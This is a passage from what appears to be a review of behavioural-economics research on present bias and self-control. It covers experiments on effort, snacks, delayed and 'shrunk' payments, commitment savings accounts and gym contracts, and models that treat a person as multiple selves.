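The same subjects also divided $20 between an earlier and a later payment, at several interest rates. The experimenters paid them in cash in the laboratory, so a payment "today" was immediate. Augenblick and colleagues estimated a β of 0.974 from all the choices and 0.988 from only those with a three-week delay, and they could not distinguish the second figure from 1. When subjects faced the same pair of dates twice, three weeks apart, they allocated only 47 cents more to the earlier payment once it was immediate, a difference that could easily be chance. A person's β for money was almost uncorrelated with their β for work (−0.05).

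Earlier experiments had often found present bias in choices about money, but we have good reasons to distrust those results. The theory is about when people enjoy or suffer things, and few people spend a payment as soon as they get it. If someone can borrow and save at 5%, she should accept any offer to wait that pays more than 5% and turn down any that pays less, however impatient she is. If she wants to spend now, she can borrow against the later payment. We could therefore infer the interest rate available to her from her choices, but not how patient she is.

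A subject who distrusts the experimenter can also look present-biased, even if she discounts exponentially. She may take $50 today because she doubts that he will remember to pay her next month. If both payments are in the future, she has to trust him either way, so the doubt matters less. Augenblick and colleagues cite several studies in which present bias almost disappeared on average once the experimenters made both payments equally reliable and equally easy to collect.

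Using work instead of money avoids most of these problems, because students can't save transcribed lines of Greek as they can save money. It doesn't avoid them completely, though. As Augenblick and colleagues admit, a student with a heavy session ahead could skip the laundry that day, which would spread the burden in a way the experimenters couldn't see.

### Apples and Mars bars

Food offered in person is also hard to save or borrow. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered in a week. They could choose fruit (an apple or a banana) or junk food (Mars bars, Snickers, crisps or coated nuts). A week later, the experimenters returned and asked each person again what they wanted. They pretended not to know the first answer, and showed each person a list containing only names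 to support the pretence.

About half of the 200 participants chose junk food in advance, and about 83% chose it on the day. About 70 of the 99 people who had first chosen fruit switched to junk food, while about five of the 101 who had first chosen junk food switched to fruit.

Read and van Leeuwen explain the pattern with the beta-delta formula. Suppose fruit gives 25 units of utility now and 200 later, while a chocolate bar gives 100 now and 100 later. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, a person choosing on the spot values fruit at 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate at 100 + 50 = 150. When the person chooses a week ahead, β halves both the immediate and the later utilities, so fruit is worth 112.5 and chocolate 100.

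Misjudging how hungry they would be cannot explain why people reversed their choices. The experiment tested for this by having some people choose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon. People did misjudge their future appetites. Among those who would get their snack after lunch, 44% chose junk food in advance if they were hungry at the time, compared with 26% if they had just eaten. But among people who had just eaten on both occasions, the share choosing junk food still rose from 26% to about 70%, even though their appetite when they first chose was a good guide to how they would feel a week later.

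### When the choice is certain to count

In the Berkeley experiment, a decision made on the day had only a 9% chance of being carried out, so the temptation was never quite immediate. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, tested whether this matters. He hired workers on an online job marketplace to count the zeros in strings of 16 digits. They divided 360 of these tasks between a Wednesday and the following Wednesday, first on the Monday before and then again on the first Wednesday. He varied what they still didn't know when they made the second decision:

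| Still uncertain on the day | Chance that the decision would count | Estimated β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate and which day's decision | 10% | 0.895 | 0.058 |
| Exchange rate only | 20% | 0.775 | 0.128 |
| Which day's decision only | 50% | 0.336 | 0.213 |
| Nothing | 100% | 0.281 | 0.190 |

A β of 0.281 means that workers gave today's effort about 3.6 times the weight of next week's. If this is right, most experiments of this type greatly understate present bias, because nearly all of them pick one decision at random from many. Reddinger cites similar results from an older study of hypothetical choices by Keren and Roelofsma, in which 82% preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks, but only 37% preferred $50 in 26 weeks to $55 in 30. When every payment had only a 50% chance of arriving, the figures were 39% and 33%, so the extra preference for immediate payment had nearly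 disappeared.

These results suggest that some of what looks like impatience is a taste for certainty, like the one behind the Allais choices. But the 0.281 estimate is shaky because it comes from one exchange rate, with two decisions per worker, and relies on a cost curve that Reddinger estimated from other people. The estimates at 50% and 100% are too close to tell apart, so certainty may matter less than knowing the exchange rate, or than having a fairly good chance that the decision will count. Reddinger also reports that a review of earlier experiments put the average β for work between 0.90 and 0.99, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results.

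### People who did the work at once

Freeman and Laughren (2024) found in *Task completion without commitment* that people often did unpleasant work early instead of putting it off. They gave participants at a Canadian university a batch of chores to finish on one of two or three days, for a fixed payment at the end of the week. The number of chores depended on the day chosen. When there were two possible days, participants chose to do the work immediately 78% of the time, and 52% of the time when waiting would have meant fewer chores. Of the 82 people in the analysis, 50 were time-consistent in every test. To fit these choices, β would have to be above 1.

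The difference may come from the type of decision. The Berkeley students could do some of the work now and the rest later, whereas Freeman and Laughren's participants had to either finish the whole batch in one day or put it off, and many people like to get such work out of the way. Freeman and Laughren show that none of the usual theories, including beta-delta discounting, dread of future work and the nuisance of having to remember a task, accounts well for both results. A person's β is therefore not fixed from one decision to the next.

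### Two agents or one?

When someone reverses her choice only because time has passed, no stable ranking of dated outcomes fits both decisions. A defender of utility maximisation can let her ranking depend on the day she chooses. Unlike inventing a new utility function for every choice, this still rules out some patterns of behaviour, because β, the extra discount she applies to everything after the present, stays the same from day to day. But the defender must then give up the claim that she has one stable set of goals.

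Each student might seem to be two agents, one who schedules the work and one who postpones it. Strotz went further and called a person over time "an infinity of individuals". He compared such a person to a family of brothers, each of whom cares about all the brothers, though not equally. The eldest decides how to divide the income from an estate over the years, but he will die within the year, and the next brother will then take over and revise the plan to suit himself.

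The formula predicts the same choices whether we describe one person whose tastes shift or a series of people with different tastes, because the Monday self and the Tuesday self discount in exactly the same way from different starting days. Commitment doesn't settle which description is right either. Someone who expected a medicine to make her crave gambling might give her bank card to a friend, and we could explain this without supposing that part of her already wanted to gamble. Her commitment does show that she disagrees now with what she expects to want later.

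Ainslie's Picoeconomics describes a person as a population of learned processes that compete for reward, with no central self in charge. Processes that dominate at different times stay distinct and have to bargain with one another. A smoker may see tonight's cigarette as a test case. If she smokes it, she will expect to give in tomorrow too, so she stands to lose her hopes of good health as well as tonight's abstinence. Such bargains hold best when they set a clear rule, such as no smoking at all, because vaguer rules make exceptions easier to justify.

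If that is right, people should become more patient when they see a choice as the first of many like it, even if the delays stay the same. A series of selves who don't regard their choices as precedents would have no reason to become more patient. The Berkeley and Amsterdam experiments did not test this, but Read and van Leeuwen noticed that many participants felt they ought to take the snack they had first chosen, until the experimenters told them they could have any of the snacks. The participants may have felt bound by their earlier plan, or they may just have been polite to the experimenters.

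## Hyperbolic valuations when nothing is delayed

Economists often infer present bias by asking people, in a single sitting, what delayed payments are worth to them today. People typically take a lot off $50 for the first month of delay, but much less for each month after that. These answers fit hyperbolic discounting, and they also fit the idea that a person is a series of selves who each favour the present. But delayed payments are hard to value, because someone who discounts exponentially has to apply the same percentage reduction for each month of delay. If she misjudges the result, her answers can look hyperbolic even though her preferences are time-consistent.

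### Shrinking a payment instead of delaying it

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by keeping the arithmetic and removing the delay. They asked subjects to value $50 "shrunk" 12 times instead of $50 paid in 12 months. Each shrinking took off 4% of what was left, and they paid any earnings immediately. They call this kind of task an atemporal mirror.

The right answer is 50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64. It doesn't depend on anyone's patience or self-control, because nobody has to wait.

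Subjects answered by choosing between the shrunken $50 and a plain sum, which fell by $2 from one row of a list to the next. The shrunken payment is worth $30.64, so a subject earns the most by taking the plain sum when it is $32 or more and the shrunken payment otherwise. If she values the shrunken payment at only $20, she will accept $22 instead and lose $8.64 if that row determines her pay. If she values it at $40, she will turn down $38 and could lose $7.36.

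To look hyperbolic, she has to undervalue payments after a few shrinkings and overvalue them after many. The answers in this table are invented to show the pattern:

| Times shrunk | Correct value of $50 | Her answer | Loss per shrinking implied by her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48.00 | $46 | 8% |
| 12 | $30.64 | $28 | 4.7% |
| 84 | $1.62 | $10 | 1.9% |

If she had given the same answers about months of delay, an economist would have concluded that she was impatient about the near future and patient about the distant future.

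Real subjects made errors of this kind. Enke and colleagues recruited 500 people online, who each did 18 mirror tasks and 18 matching tasks with hypothetical payments delayed by up to seven years. The main comparison uses only the set of tasks each person did first, which was the delays for 254 people and the mirrors for 246. The yearly discount rate implied by their answers fell by nearly six percentage points for each extra year of delay, and by about five points for every 12 extra shrinkings.

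Enke and colleagues then fitted the beta-delta formula, in which a β below 1 normally indicates present bias. For the mirrors, they estimated a δ of 0.96, which is correct. They also estimated a β of 0.85, although nothing in the task was delayed. In effect, subjects took about 15% off any payment that needed shrinking, on top of the 4% for each step. For the delayed payments, β was 0.77. If people make the same errors about delays as about mirrors, those errors would explain about two-thirds of this apparent present bias.

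People who put a low value on a mirror also tended to put a low value on the matching delayed payment, with a correlation of 0.34 after controlling for the number of months or shrinkings. This is about as high as the correlation between people's answers to identical questions about delayed money several months apart. Since everyone should have valued the mirrors identically, differences between people's mirror valuations must come from errors. These could come from bad arithmetic or from a habit such as always switching near the middle of the list, which would also produce related answers in the two tasks but isn't a preference about time.

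### Doubt, inconsistency and algebra

Enke and colleagues also looked for signs of error in ordinary choices about delay. After each list of choices, they asked people how certain they were that the payment's value to them really fell within the range their choices implied. Cognitive uncertainty is the chance people gave that it fell outside that range. The researchers repeated two of the lists to see whether people gave the same answers. In one experiment, 645 people chose between hypothetical sums of money. In another, 500 people chose between food-delivery vouchers, with a one in four chance of receiving one they had picked. Each voucher was valid for only a week, so it was hard to save.

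In the money experiment, people had some doubt about 75% of their decisions and changed their answers in 60% of the repeated lists. The doubtful decisions were much more hyperbolic. The implied yearly discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 between delays of one month and seven years when people had doubts, and by a factor of 2 when they had none. Among decisions with neither doubt nor inconsistency, the decline was 10% as strong as among the rest.

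The relationship also held when Enke and colleagues compared the same person's more and less certain answers, so it doesn't seem to come only from other differences between confident and doubtful people, such as how good they are at saving. They conclude that confident people are nearly exponential discounters and that errors cause at least 90% of the decline in impatience. This seems a little too strong, since even fully confident decisions implied a β of 0.87 for money, though it was 0.95 for vouchers.

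In a third test, Enke and colleagues made the choices harder. They gave 302 people the money task with either the payments or the dates written as algebra, so that $40 became "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", and allowed them 25 seconds. Average cognitive uncertainty rose from 22% to 35%. The implied yearly discount rate fell by 8.8 percentage points for each extra year of delay, compared with 6.9 points in the ordinary version. We can't separate the effect of the algebra from that of the time limit, but both make it harder to calculate without giving anyone a reason to care more about the present.

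The common cause seems to be that people's answers respond too little to the length of the delay. This can also make their choices intransitive. Suppose someone takes 20% off for any wait of six months, but only 30% off for a wait of a year. She would swap $50 in a year for $40 in six months, and then swap that for $32 today. Yet she values the original $50 at $35 today. Enke and colleagues found this inconsistency to be about as strong for mirrors as for delays. A committee of subagents could produce such a cycle, as with the academic and his contracts, but bad arithmetic is a simpler explanation when the cycle also appears without any delay.

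### Asking for a delay instead of a price

If uncertain people drift towards the middle of whatever scale they are given, asking them for a delay instead of a value should reverse the pattern. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, tested this with 300 people. Some said how much a delayed payment was worth today, and the others said how long a delay would make the payment worth the same as a smaller sum today. The first group's answers were hyperbolic, but the second group looked patient about short delays and impatient about long ones.

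Suppose someone thinks a short delay takes 3% off a payment's value. If we ask her to price the delayed payment, the right answer is near the top of the list, so drifting towards the middle makes her price too low and she looks impatient. If we ask her which delay takes off 3%, the right answer is near the short end of the list, so drifting towards the middle makes her choose too long a delay and she looks patient. If she instead put extra weight on the present, she would look impatient about short delays in both versions.

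In another of Shubatt and Yang's experiments, people simply chose between two payments or streams of payments, and some of the hyperbolic pattern remained. Shubatt and Yang suggest that asking for prices exaggerates a real tendency. Errors could also explain part of what remains. Shubatt and Yang compared hyperbolic discounting with a model in which people discount exponentially but make more mistakes when two options are hard to compare. Across about 1,100 problems, the exponential model with errors explained 89% of the variation in how often people chose each option, compared with 79% for hyperbolic discounting, which had the same number of parameters.

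### Did people understand the mirrors?

Most criticism of mirrors concerns their use in studies of risk. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value both lotteries and riskless versions of them, called mirrors. For example, the mirror of a 10% chance of $25 pays 10% of $25 for certain. People's valuations of the mirrors differed from the amounts paid in much the same way as their valuations of lotteries differed from expected value.

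Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and argued that his experiment's design had confused people. The similarity came from the 75% of subjects who made mistakes on comprehension questions. Oprea replied that medians hid the errors of the other 25%, whose answers as a whole still leaned in the same direction. He also argued that his critics had overestimated how many people were confused.

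*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports new data from more than 4,000 people, which mostly favour the critics. In some of the riskless tasks, people chose between a stated sum and one they had to calculate. Someone who maximised their earnings would have picked the stated sum half the time. Subjects picked it 64% of the time, and chose the safe option in the matching gambles 76% of the time. When they had to fill in a table showing what each option paid before choosing, the figure for the riskless tasks fell to 55%, while the one for the gambles hardly changed. The remaining bias came largely from people whose tables showed they had mistaken a certain payment for a gamble.

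This objection applies less well to the study of delay. People who saw "$50 shrunk 12 times" had little reason to think of waiting. The instructions repeatedly said that payment was immediate, and those who did the mirrors first didn't know that questions about delay would follow. Some may have misunderstood the shrinking, for example by subtracting 4% of the original $50 each time. But that mistake would leave nothing after 25 shrinkings, whereas subjects overvalued payments that had shrunk many times.

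Bernheim and colleagues' doubts about confidence ratings seem more serious. They asked people why they weren't fully confident in their choices about risk. In 87% of cases, a top-rated reason was compatible with having chosen well, such as knowing that a gamble might turn out badly. A top-rated reason implied a possible mistake in only 22% of cases. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because some people gave two reasons equal weight.) Similarly, someone may be unsure what $50 in seven years is worth to her simply because she doesn't know what she will need then, which isn't an error. Enke and colleagues checked that people understood the question wasn't about whether the money would arrive, but this doesn't rule out other doubts that are compatible with choosing well. The repeated lists and the algebra are therefore better evidence of error than the confidence ratings.

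### Why the reversals over work survive

Enke and colleagues point out that their findings don't undermine every measure of present bias. An experimenter can ask people to choose between money today and money in six months, and then between money in six months and money in a year. Both waits are six months, so someone who misjudges what a six-month wait is worth should make much the same error in both choices. If she is less patient in the first choice, this kind of error is unlikely to be the reason.

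In their own data, the yearly discount rate was three to four percentage points higher when the earlier payment was immediate. The mirrors showed the opposite effect, and the gap was no larger among people with more doubts. So there seems to be a small present bias about money that isn't due to error. By a rough calculation, the gap corresponds to a β of about 0.97, close to the estimate for the Berkeley students' choices about money.

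The Berkeley effort experiment is protected in the same way, because any student who found the exchange rates confusing had the same difficulty in advance and on the day. Errors could explain the postponement only if they shifted towards doing less work once the first date arrived. The Amsterdam employees who switched from fruit to Mars bars did not have to do any arithmetic.

So a hyperbolic curve for money is poor evidence that a person contains conflicting selves, but the reversals over work and food still need another explanation. Enke and colleagues think errors may also distort choices about consumption, which can be just as hard to weigh up, and call for experiments to test this. They also cite evidence that confusion can inflate the apparent demand for commitment devices.

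Even if these valuations are errors, they are evidence against the claim that people act as if they maximise utility, because subjects made systematic mistakes when they could have earned more by valuing the mirrors correctly. An agent with one goal can therefore behave inconsistently by pursuing it badly. People may partly recognise that they make such mistakes. In an earlier working paper, Enke and Graeber found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

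## Gym contracts and locked savings accounts

A person who distrusts her future choices can lock up her savings, or agree to lose money if she skips the gym. Someone with one stable set of goals gains nothing from such restrictions, so economists often treat demand for them as the clearest behavioural sign of internal conflict. People also accept commitments by mistake, out of politeness, or to keep money away from relatives, and it takes careful experiments to tell these reasons apart.

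### Why anyone would give up an option

Suppose a woman can have $80 for certain, or $80 only if she goes to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. If she is time-consistent, the second offer cannot be better than the first. If she would go 12 times anyway, she gets $80 either way. If she wouldn't, some visits will not be worth the effort to her, and she already thinks she should skip them. She would prefer the conditional offer only if she expects to skip visits she now wants to make.

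She therefore has to foresee that she will reverse her plans. Economists use β to measure her actual present bias and β̃ for the β she expects to have later. The two are equal if she is fully aware of her bias. If she is unaware of it, β̃ is 1 and she expects to follow her plans.

Suppose each visit brings later health benefits worth $8, and the effort of going costs her between $0 and $10 on a given day, with every amount equally likely. She wants to go whenever the effort costs less than $8, which is 80% of days. With a β̃ of 0.8, she expects to go when it costs less than $6.40, or on 64% of days. With a β of 0.5, she actually goes only when it costs less than $4, or on 40% of days.

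Even if she foresees a problem, she may not want a contract. She thinks a $2 fine for each missed day would make her go on exactly the 80% of days when she wants to. The extra visits would be worth about 13 cents a day to her, after subtracting the effort. But she would pay the fine on the other 20% of days, which averages 40 cents a day over all days. A $4.50 fine would get her to the gym every day, but some visits would be so unpleasant that she would again lose on average.

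*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this result. When there is a moderate chance that an action will turn out not to be worth doing, the beta-delta formula predicts almost no demand for commitment. People who turn down commitment may therefore be present-biased and know it. It is harder to explain why so many people accept commitment.

### Locked accounts in the Philippines

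Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a rural bank on the island of Mindanao, then offered a new savings account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Clients picked a date or a target balance and could not withdraw their money until they reached it, except after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. Although the account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, 202 clients (28%) opened it.

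The survey included hypothetical choices between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and between 200 pesos in six months and a larger sum in seven. About 27% of clients were more patient in the later choice, as present bias predicts, and 20% were more patient in the earlier one. Women who showed present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account, though the estimate is imprecise. For men, the difference was under five points and could easily be due to chance.

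Both waits lasted a month, so errors in valuing delay are an unlikely cause. However, nobody observed clients changing their minds. Similar questions about rice and ice cream, which are closer to the temptations the theory describes, did not predict who opened an account.

After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients assigned to receive the offer than in a control group, a difference of about 80% of their earlier savings. Part of the increase came from the marketing, because marketers visited clients at home or at work to talk about saving before offering the account. To separate this from the effect of the lock, Ashraf and colleagues sent marketers to another group with the same speech but no locked account. Average savings rose by 288 pesos more in the group assigned the offer than in this speech-only group, a difference statistically indistinguishable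 from zero. A few large balances make these averages unreliable. The share of clients whose savings grew at all was 5.6 percentage points higher with the offer than with the speech alone, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

Most of the accounts held little money. After a year, half still contained only the opening deposit of 100 pesos (about $2). But 110 accounts had reached their chosen date by then, and the owners of 109 of them left the money in for another term.

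Some clients may have wanted to protect their savings from other people. Ashraf and colleagues doubted that husbands were the main reason, since married women were no more likely than single women to open an account, and wives in the region usually manage the household's money. But Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary of further results from the experiment, reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when offered the account. The lock may have settled a conflict between these women and their husbands.

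### Paying $17 for a $10 visit

Many gym members seem not to foresee their own behaviour. For *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier obtained three years of attendance records for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, members could pay a flat fee of $70 to $85 a month or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. Those who paid the full monthly fee went an average of 4.4 times a month in their first six months, so each visit cost them about $17. Four in five would have saved money with the pass. Over a whole membership, the average loss was about $600 of the $1,400 paid.

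A present-biased member who knows her weakness might choose the flat fee on purpose. Once she has paid it, another visit is free, whereas each visit on the pass uses up $10, so she pays extra to make herself more likely to go. But members also seem to overestimate their attendance and delay cancelling, which this doesn't explain. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 gym-goers in a Californian shopping mall how often they expected to go in the next month. The average answer was 9.5 visits, more than twice the average in the club records. Monthly members who quit had waited an average of 2.3 full months after their last visit, at a cost of $187, although they could cancel just by sending a letter or telling the front desk.

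Members could also buy a discounted one-year contract that expired unless they renewed it. Monthly members paid more for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to still be enrolled after the first year. They may have kept planning to cancel next week because they were unaware of their present bias. DellaVigna and Malmendier note that members might instead have overestimated how easy exercise and paperwork would become, and that pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings. Forgetting could explain the late cancellations, but not the high forecasts.

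### Contracts to go more and contracts to go less

Carrera and colleagues collected both forecasts and attendance from 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Without any incentive, members expected to go 11.5 times in four weeks but went 7.2 times.

Each member also chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least 12 times. Unusually, members were offered the opposite contract too, which paid $80 only if they went 11 times or fewer. Most members faced the same pair of offers at thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

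| Threshold | Accepted the contract to go more | Accepted the contract to go less | Accepted the contract to go less, among those who accepted the one to go more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

Members who wanted to go to the gym more were more likely than other members to accept a contract to go less. If people were accepting contracts to control themselves, these members should have been especially unlikely to accept that one. A member might want to stop herself from skipping the gym, or conceivably from going too often, but she can hardly want both at the same threshold.

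Carrera and colleagues attribute this to random errors in judging what a contract is worth. When few people want something, errors increase the number who choose it. If 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, 14% will take it. The most error-prone people will tend to accept both contracts. Another explanation is that some people like to say yes, or assume that researchers would not offer them something worthless.

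It seems unlikely that members simply misread the contracts. Those who expected to go often were more likely to accept the contracts to go more and less likely to accept the contracts to go less, so they understood the difference. Excluding people who failed attention or comprehension checks barely changed the figures. Members who expected to exceed the limit by several visits accepted the contracts to go less almost as often as everyone else, so most people did not accept them because they would have met the terms anyway.

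Accepting a contract is therefore a poor measure of self-knowledge, and Carrera and colleagues used prices to build a better one. Suppose a gym member expects to go 8 times at one rate of pay per visit, and 9 times if the rate rises by $1. If she is time-consistent, the rise should be worth about $8.50 to her. If she would give up $10 for it, the other $1.50 must be what she would pay to make herself go more. People can overstate or understate these prices, so their errors should cancel out on average.

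On this measure, members would pay about $1.78 for each extra visit that an incentive induced, so on average they expected to go less than they wanted. Carrera and colleagues estimated an average present-bias parameter (β) of 0.55 and a perceived value (β̃) of 0.84, so members were aware of roughly a third of their present bias. But this awareness hardly predicted who accepted a contract to go more.

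Making people more aware that they might overestimate their gym attendance lowered demand for these contracts. Carrera and colleagues showed some members a graph of their past attendance and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their own by about one visit a week. These members would pay a larger premium over their expected earnings for each dollar of incentive, but they were eight percentage points less likely to accept the contracts to go more. The imaginary gym-goer with the $2 fine helps explain why. She expects to pay the fine on a fifth of days while she believes her β is 0.8, but on half of them if she learns it is 0.5, which makes the contract look worse.

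Some members received the 12-visit contract at random, regardless of what they had chosen. It raised attendance by 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it and by 4.0 among those who had not. But 35% of those who had wanted it missed the target. Carrera and colleagues estimate that accepting this contract left people worse off by almost $19 on average, judged by their own long-run preferences. A 2024 reanalysis of the data confirmed all of the main results, according to FORRT's entry for *Who Chooses Commitment?* in an online atlas of replications. The entry lists no repeat of the test at another gym.

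These results weaken the case for a far-sighted self when that case rests only on people accepting commitments. In the Philippines, nobody offered clients an account that made saving harder, so we don't know how many said yes to please the marketer at the door. Some of the Berkeley students who took commitment when it was free might have agreed to anything. The price measure is stronger evidence that people know about a conflict between what they want and what they will do, and it suggests that the average person is only modestly aware of it.

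### Expecting too much free time

A person may also abandon her plans because she keeps underestimating how busy she will be. Her postponements then result from a mistaken belief and need not involve any conflict between her goals. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, tried to separate this over-optimism from present bias by reminding people of their own past behaviour.

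In the experiment, 209 undergraduates had ten dull tasks to do each week, which involved setting on-screen sliders to particular numbers. On Monday morning, each student divided the tasks between Monday and Wednesday evenings, and on Monday evening they could divide them again. In exchange for doing extra tasks, students could commit to the morning's plan, which raised the chance that it would apply from 20% to 80%. In the second week, half the students first saw a neutral summary of whether they had moved any tasks the week before and how their actual bedtimes compared with their predictions.

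If a student postpones work only because of present bias, the summary should not change how she divides it, because the tasks are still as unpleasant on Monday evening and she still cares as little about Wednesday. But she may now see that she needs commitment and pay more for it. If she postpones because she is over-optimistic, she learns from the summary that her Mondays are busier than she thought, so she should plan less work for that evening and have less to postpone.

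Breig and colleagues found both responses. Students who postponed more work in the first week also tended to postpone more in the second, but only if they had not seen the summary. Seeing the summary also made postponers willing to do more extra work in exchange for commitment, almost half a task more for each task they had put off. Breig and colleagues compared each student who saw the summary with a similar one who did not, and on that basis attributed 39% of cases of changed plans to over-optimism, 25% to present bias and 21% to both.

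These percentages are rough, because only about 15% of the students (some 31 people) had postponed any work in the first week, and about as many had brought work forward. A comparison with a single other student also leaves a lot of room for chance. Ainslie suggests that people treat their choices as precedents. If so, a reminder of last week's lapse could make a present-biased student more resolute without changing her beliefs about her free time. However, much of the effect seems to have come from students planning less work for Monday in the first place, though that estimate is imprecise.

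Over-optimism about time could also explain some of the missed gym visits, but not the prices that Carrera and colleagues measured. A member who only overestimates her free time has no reason to pay more for an incentive than she expects to gain from it, or to pay a larger premium once she learns how rarely she goes.

### Commitments with more at stake

Carrera and colleagues compiled acceptance rates from 33 studies of commitment. For contracts with a penalty, the average was 47% when people risked money the researchers had given them and 22% when they risked their own. The studies differ in many other ways, but we would expect such a gap if some people accept commitments casually when little of their own is at stake. Stronger evidence that people want commitment comes from cases where they give something up to get it. Breig and colleagues cite two such cases, Schilbach's study of commitments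 to limit drinking and Casaburi and Macchiavello's study of Kenya's dairy trade, where 93% chose infrequent payments that worked as a commitment to save.

People who do risk their own money may choose badly. *When Commitment Fails* describes another savings account in the Philippines, in which clients promised regular instalments and set their own penalty for missing them. The offer greatly increased average savings at the bank. But Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* (2022) warns that group averages in this and most similar studies can conceal harm to the people who fail, and suggests rethinking such programmes if they hurt more people than they help. The research network J-PAL (2021) reviewed twelve randomised trials of 21 savings products and is more hopeful about their use among poor savers, though it found no design that suits everyone.

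Choosing a commitment contract may be a better sign of time inconsistency once people have experience with such contracts. Carrera and colleagues cite a study by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan of data-entry workers who could repeatedly choose contracts that cut their pay if they missed a target. At first, the workers' choices had little to do with how time-inconsistent they were. After some experience with the contracts, the more time-inconsistent workers were more likely to choose them. We would expect this if people have to learn from their lapses how far to trust themselves.

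## The planner and the doer: two selves in theory and in brain scans

Self-control is puzzling if each person is a single agent, because it is unclear who is controlling whom. Several economists and psychologists have responded by modelling a person as more than one self. Their models differ over who the selves are, what each wants and how they settle conflicts.

| Model | Who the selves are | What they want | How they settle a conflict |
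|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and doers | One planner for the whole of life, and a new doer for each moment | The planner wants the best life overall, and each doer wants pleasure now | The planner sets rules, or makes the doer feel guilty |
| Long-run and short-run selves | One patient self, and a new short-run self in each period | They enjoy the same things today, but only the long-run self cares about later | The long-run self pays a cost to change what the short-run self wants |
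| Successive interests | Many learned interests that dominate at different times | Each interest seeks its own reward | They bargain, because one lapse makes the person expect others |

All three models can explain why someone would lock up her savings. It is harder to find behaviour that they can explain but a single-self model cannot. Some researchers have instead looked for the selves in brain scans.

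### A planner who makes rules

*A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling* (Embrey, 2019) credits Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin with the first economic model of this kind, published in 1981. Their planner wants to maximise utility over a whole lifetime, but the doers make the day-to-day choices, and each doer cares only about the present. If the planner wants to save for retirement, she has to influence a doer who would rather spend the money today. She can make him feel guilty about spending or impose a rule, such as never touching the savings account. Guilt spoils some of the pleasure of the money he does spend. A rule avoids the guilt but makes it hard to pay an unexpected dental bill.

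In Strotz's story of the brothers who inherit an estate, whichever brother is in charge gets his way without a struggle. In Thaler and Shefrin's model, the planner and the doer exist at the same time, so a person can feel torn while choosing.

Shefrin still thinks this is the better picture. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, compares it with models in Strotz's tradition, in which each self works out its best move given what later selves will do. He argues that such selves only ever deliberate, whereas real people also act on fast, automatic impulses, and that three decades of evidence favour the model with two systems. (He is defending his own theory, of course.)

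Embrey makes a related point about bad decisions. A student who watches television instead of doing her homework may have underestimated how likely the consequences were, underestimated how bad they would be, discounted them too heavily, or never thought about them. A single-self model can represent the first three mistakes by changing her beliefs or her utility function, but Embrey thinks the last one needs a model in which people sometimes act without deliberating. The difference matters in practice because a reminder should help someone who forgot about her exam more than someone who remembered it and didn't care enough.

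### Paying to refuse dessert

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, specify more precisely how self-control reduces utility. In each period, the long-run self moves first and can either leave the short-run self's tastes as they are or change them. Changing them reduces both selves' utility. The short-run self then chooses whatever he likes best. The size of the loss depends on how much immediate pleasure he gives up.

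Suppose a dessert gives a person 10 units of pleasure now but takes away 12 units of health later, leaving her 2 units worse off overall. In the simplest version of the model, the self-control needed to refuse it makes her worse off by g times the 10 units of pleasure she gives up, where g measures how hard she finds it to resist. She therefore refuses if 10g is less than 2, that is, if g is below 0.2. If g is 0.1, she refuses and loses 1 unit. If g is 0.3, refusing would lose her 3 units, so she eats the dessert and loses 2.

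In both cases she would be better off if the restaurant had no desserts. She would give up as much as 1 unit to avoid the dessert menu if g is 0.1, and as much as 2 if g is 0.3. Making this decision in advance also takes little effort, because the short-run self who books the restaurant in the morning doesn't care about the evening.

The beta-delta formula makes a different prediction about people who resist. With a β of 0.9, the harm to her health counts as 10.8 when the dessert arrives, which is still more than 10, so she refuses. In this model refusing takes no effort, so she has no reason to pay for a restaurant without desserts. If people who never give in to a temptation still pay to avoid it, they fit Fudenberg and Levine's model better.

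Fudenberg and Levine also think that the cost of self-control rises more than proportionally with the temptation. They base this on experiments in which people found temptations harder to resist while they were busy with another mental task. A rising cost can make someone's choices inconsistent. Suppose it equals 0.03 times the square of the pleasure given up, and the menu offers these dishes:

| Dish | Pleasure now | Cost later |
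|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 0 | 0 |
| Small cake | 5 | 6 |
| Large cake | 10 | 20 |

If the restaurant has only fruit and the small cake, refusing the cake costs 0.75 and eating it loses 1, so she has the fruit. If the large cake is also on the menu, choosing fruit means giving up 10 units of pleasure, which costs 3. Eating the large cake would lose 10. The small cake loses 1 and costs another 0.75 for resisting the large one, so she picks the small cake. Adding a dish she doesn't choose has reversed her choice between the other two, so no single ranking of the three dishes fits both choices. This can't happen if the cost is proportional to the pleasure given up.

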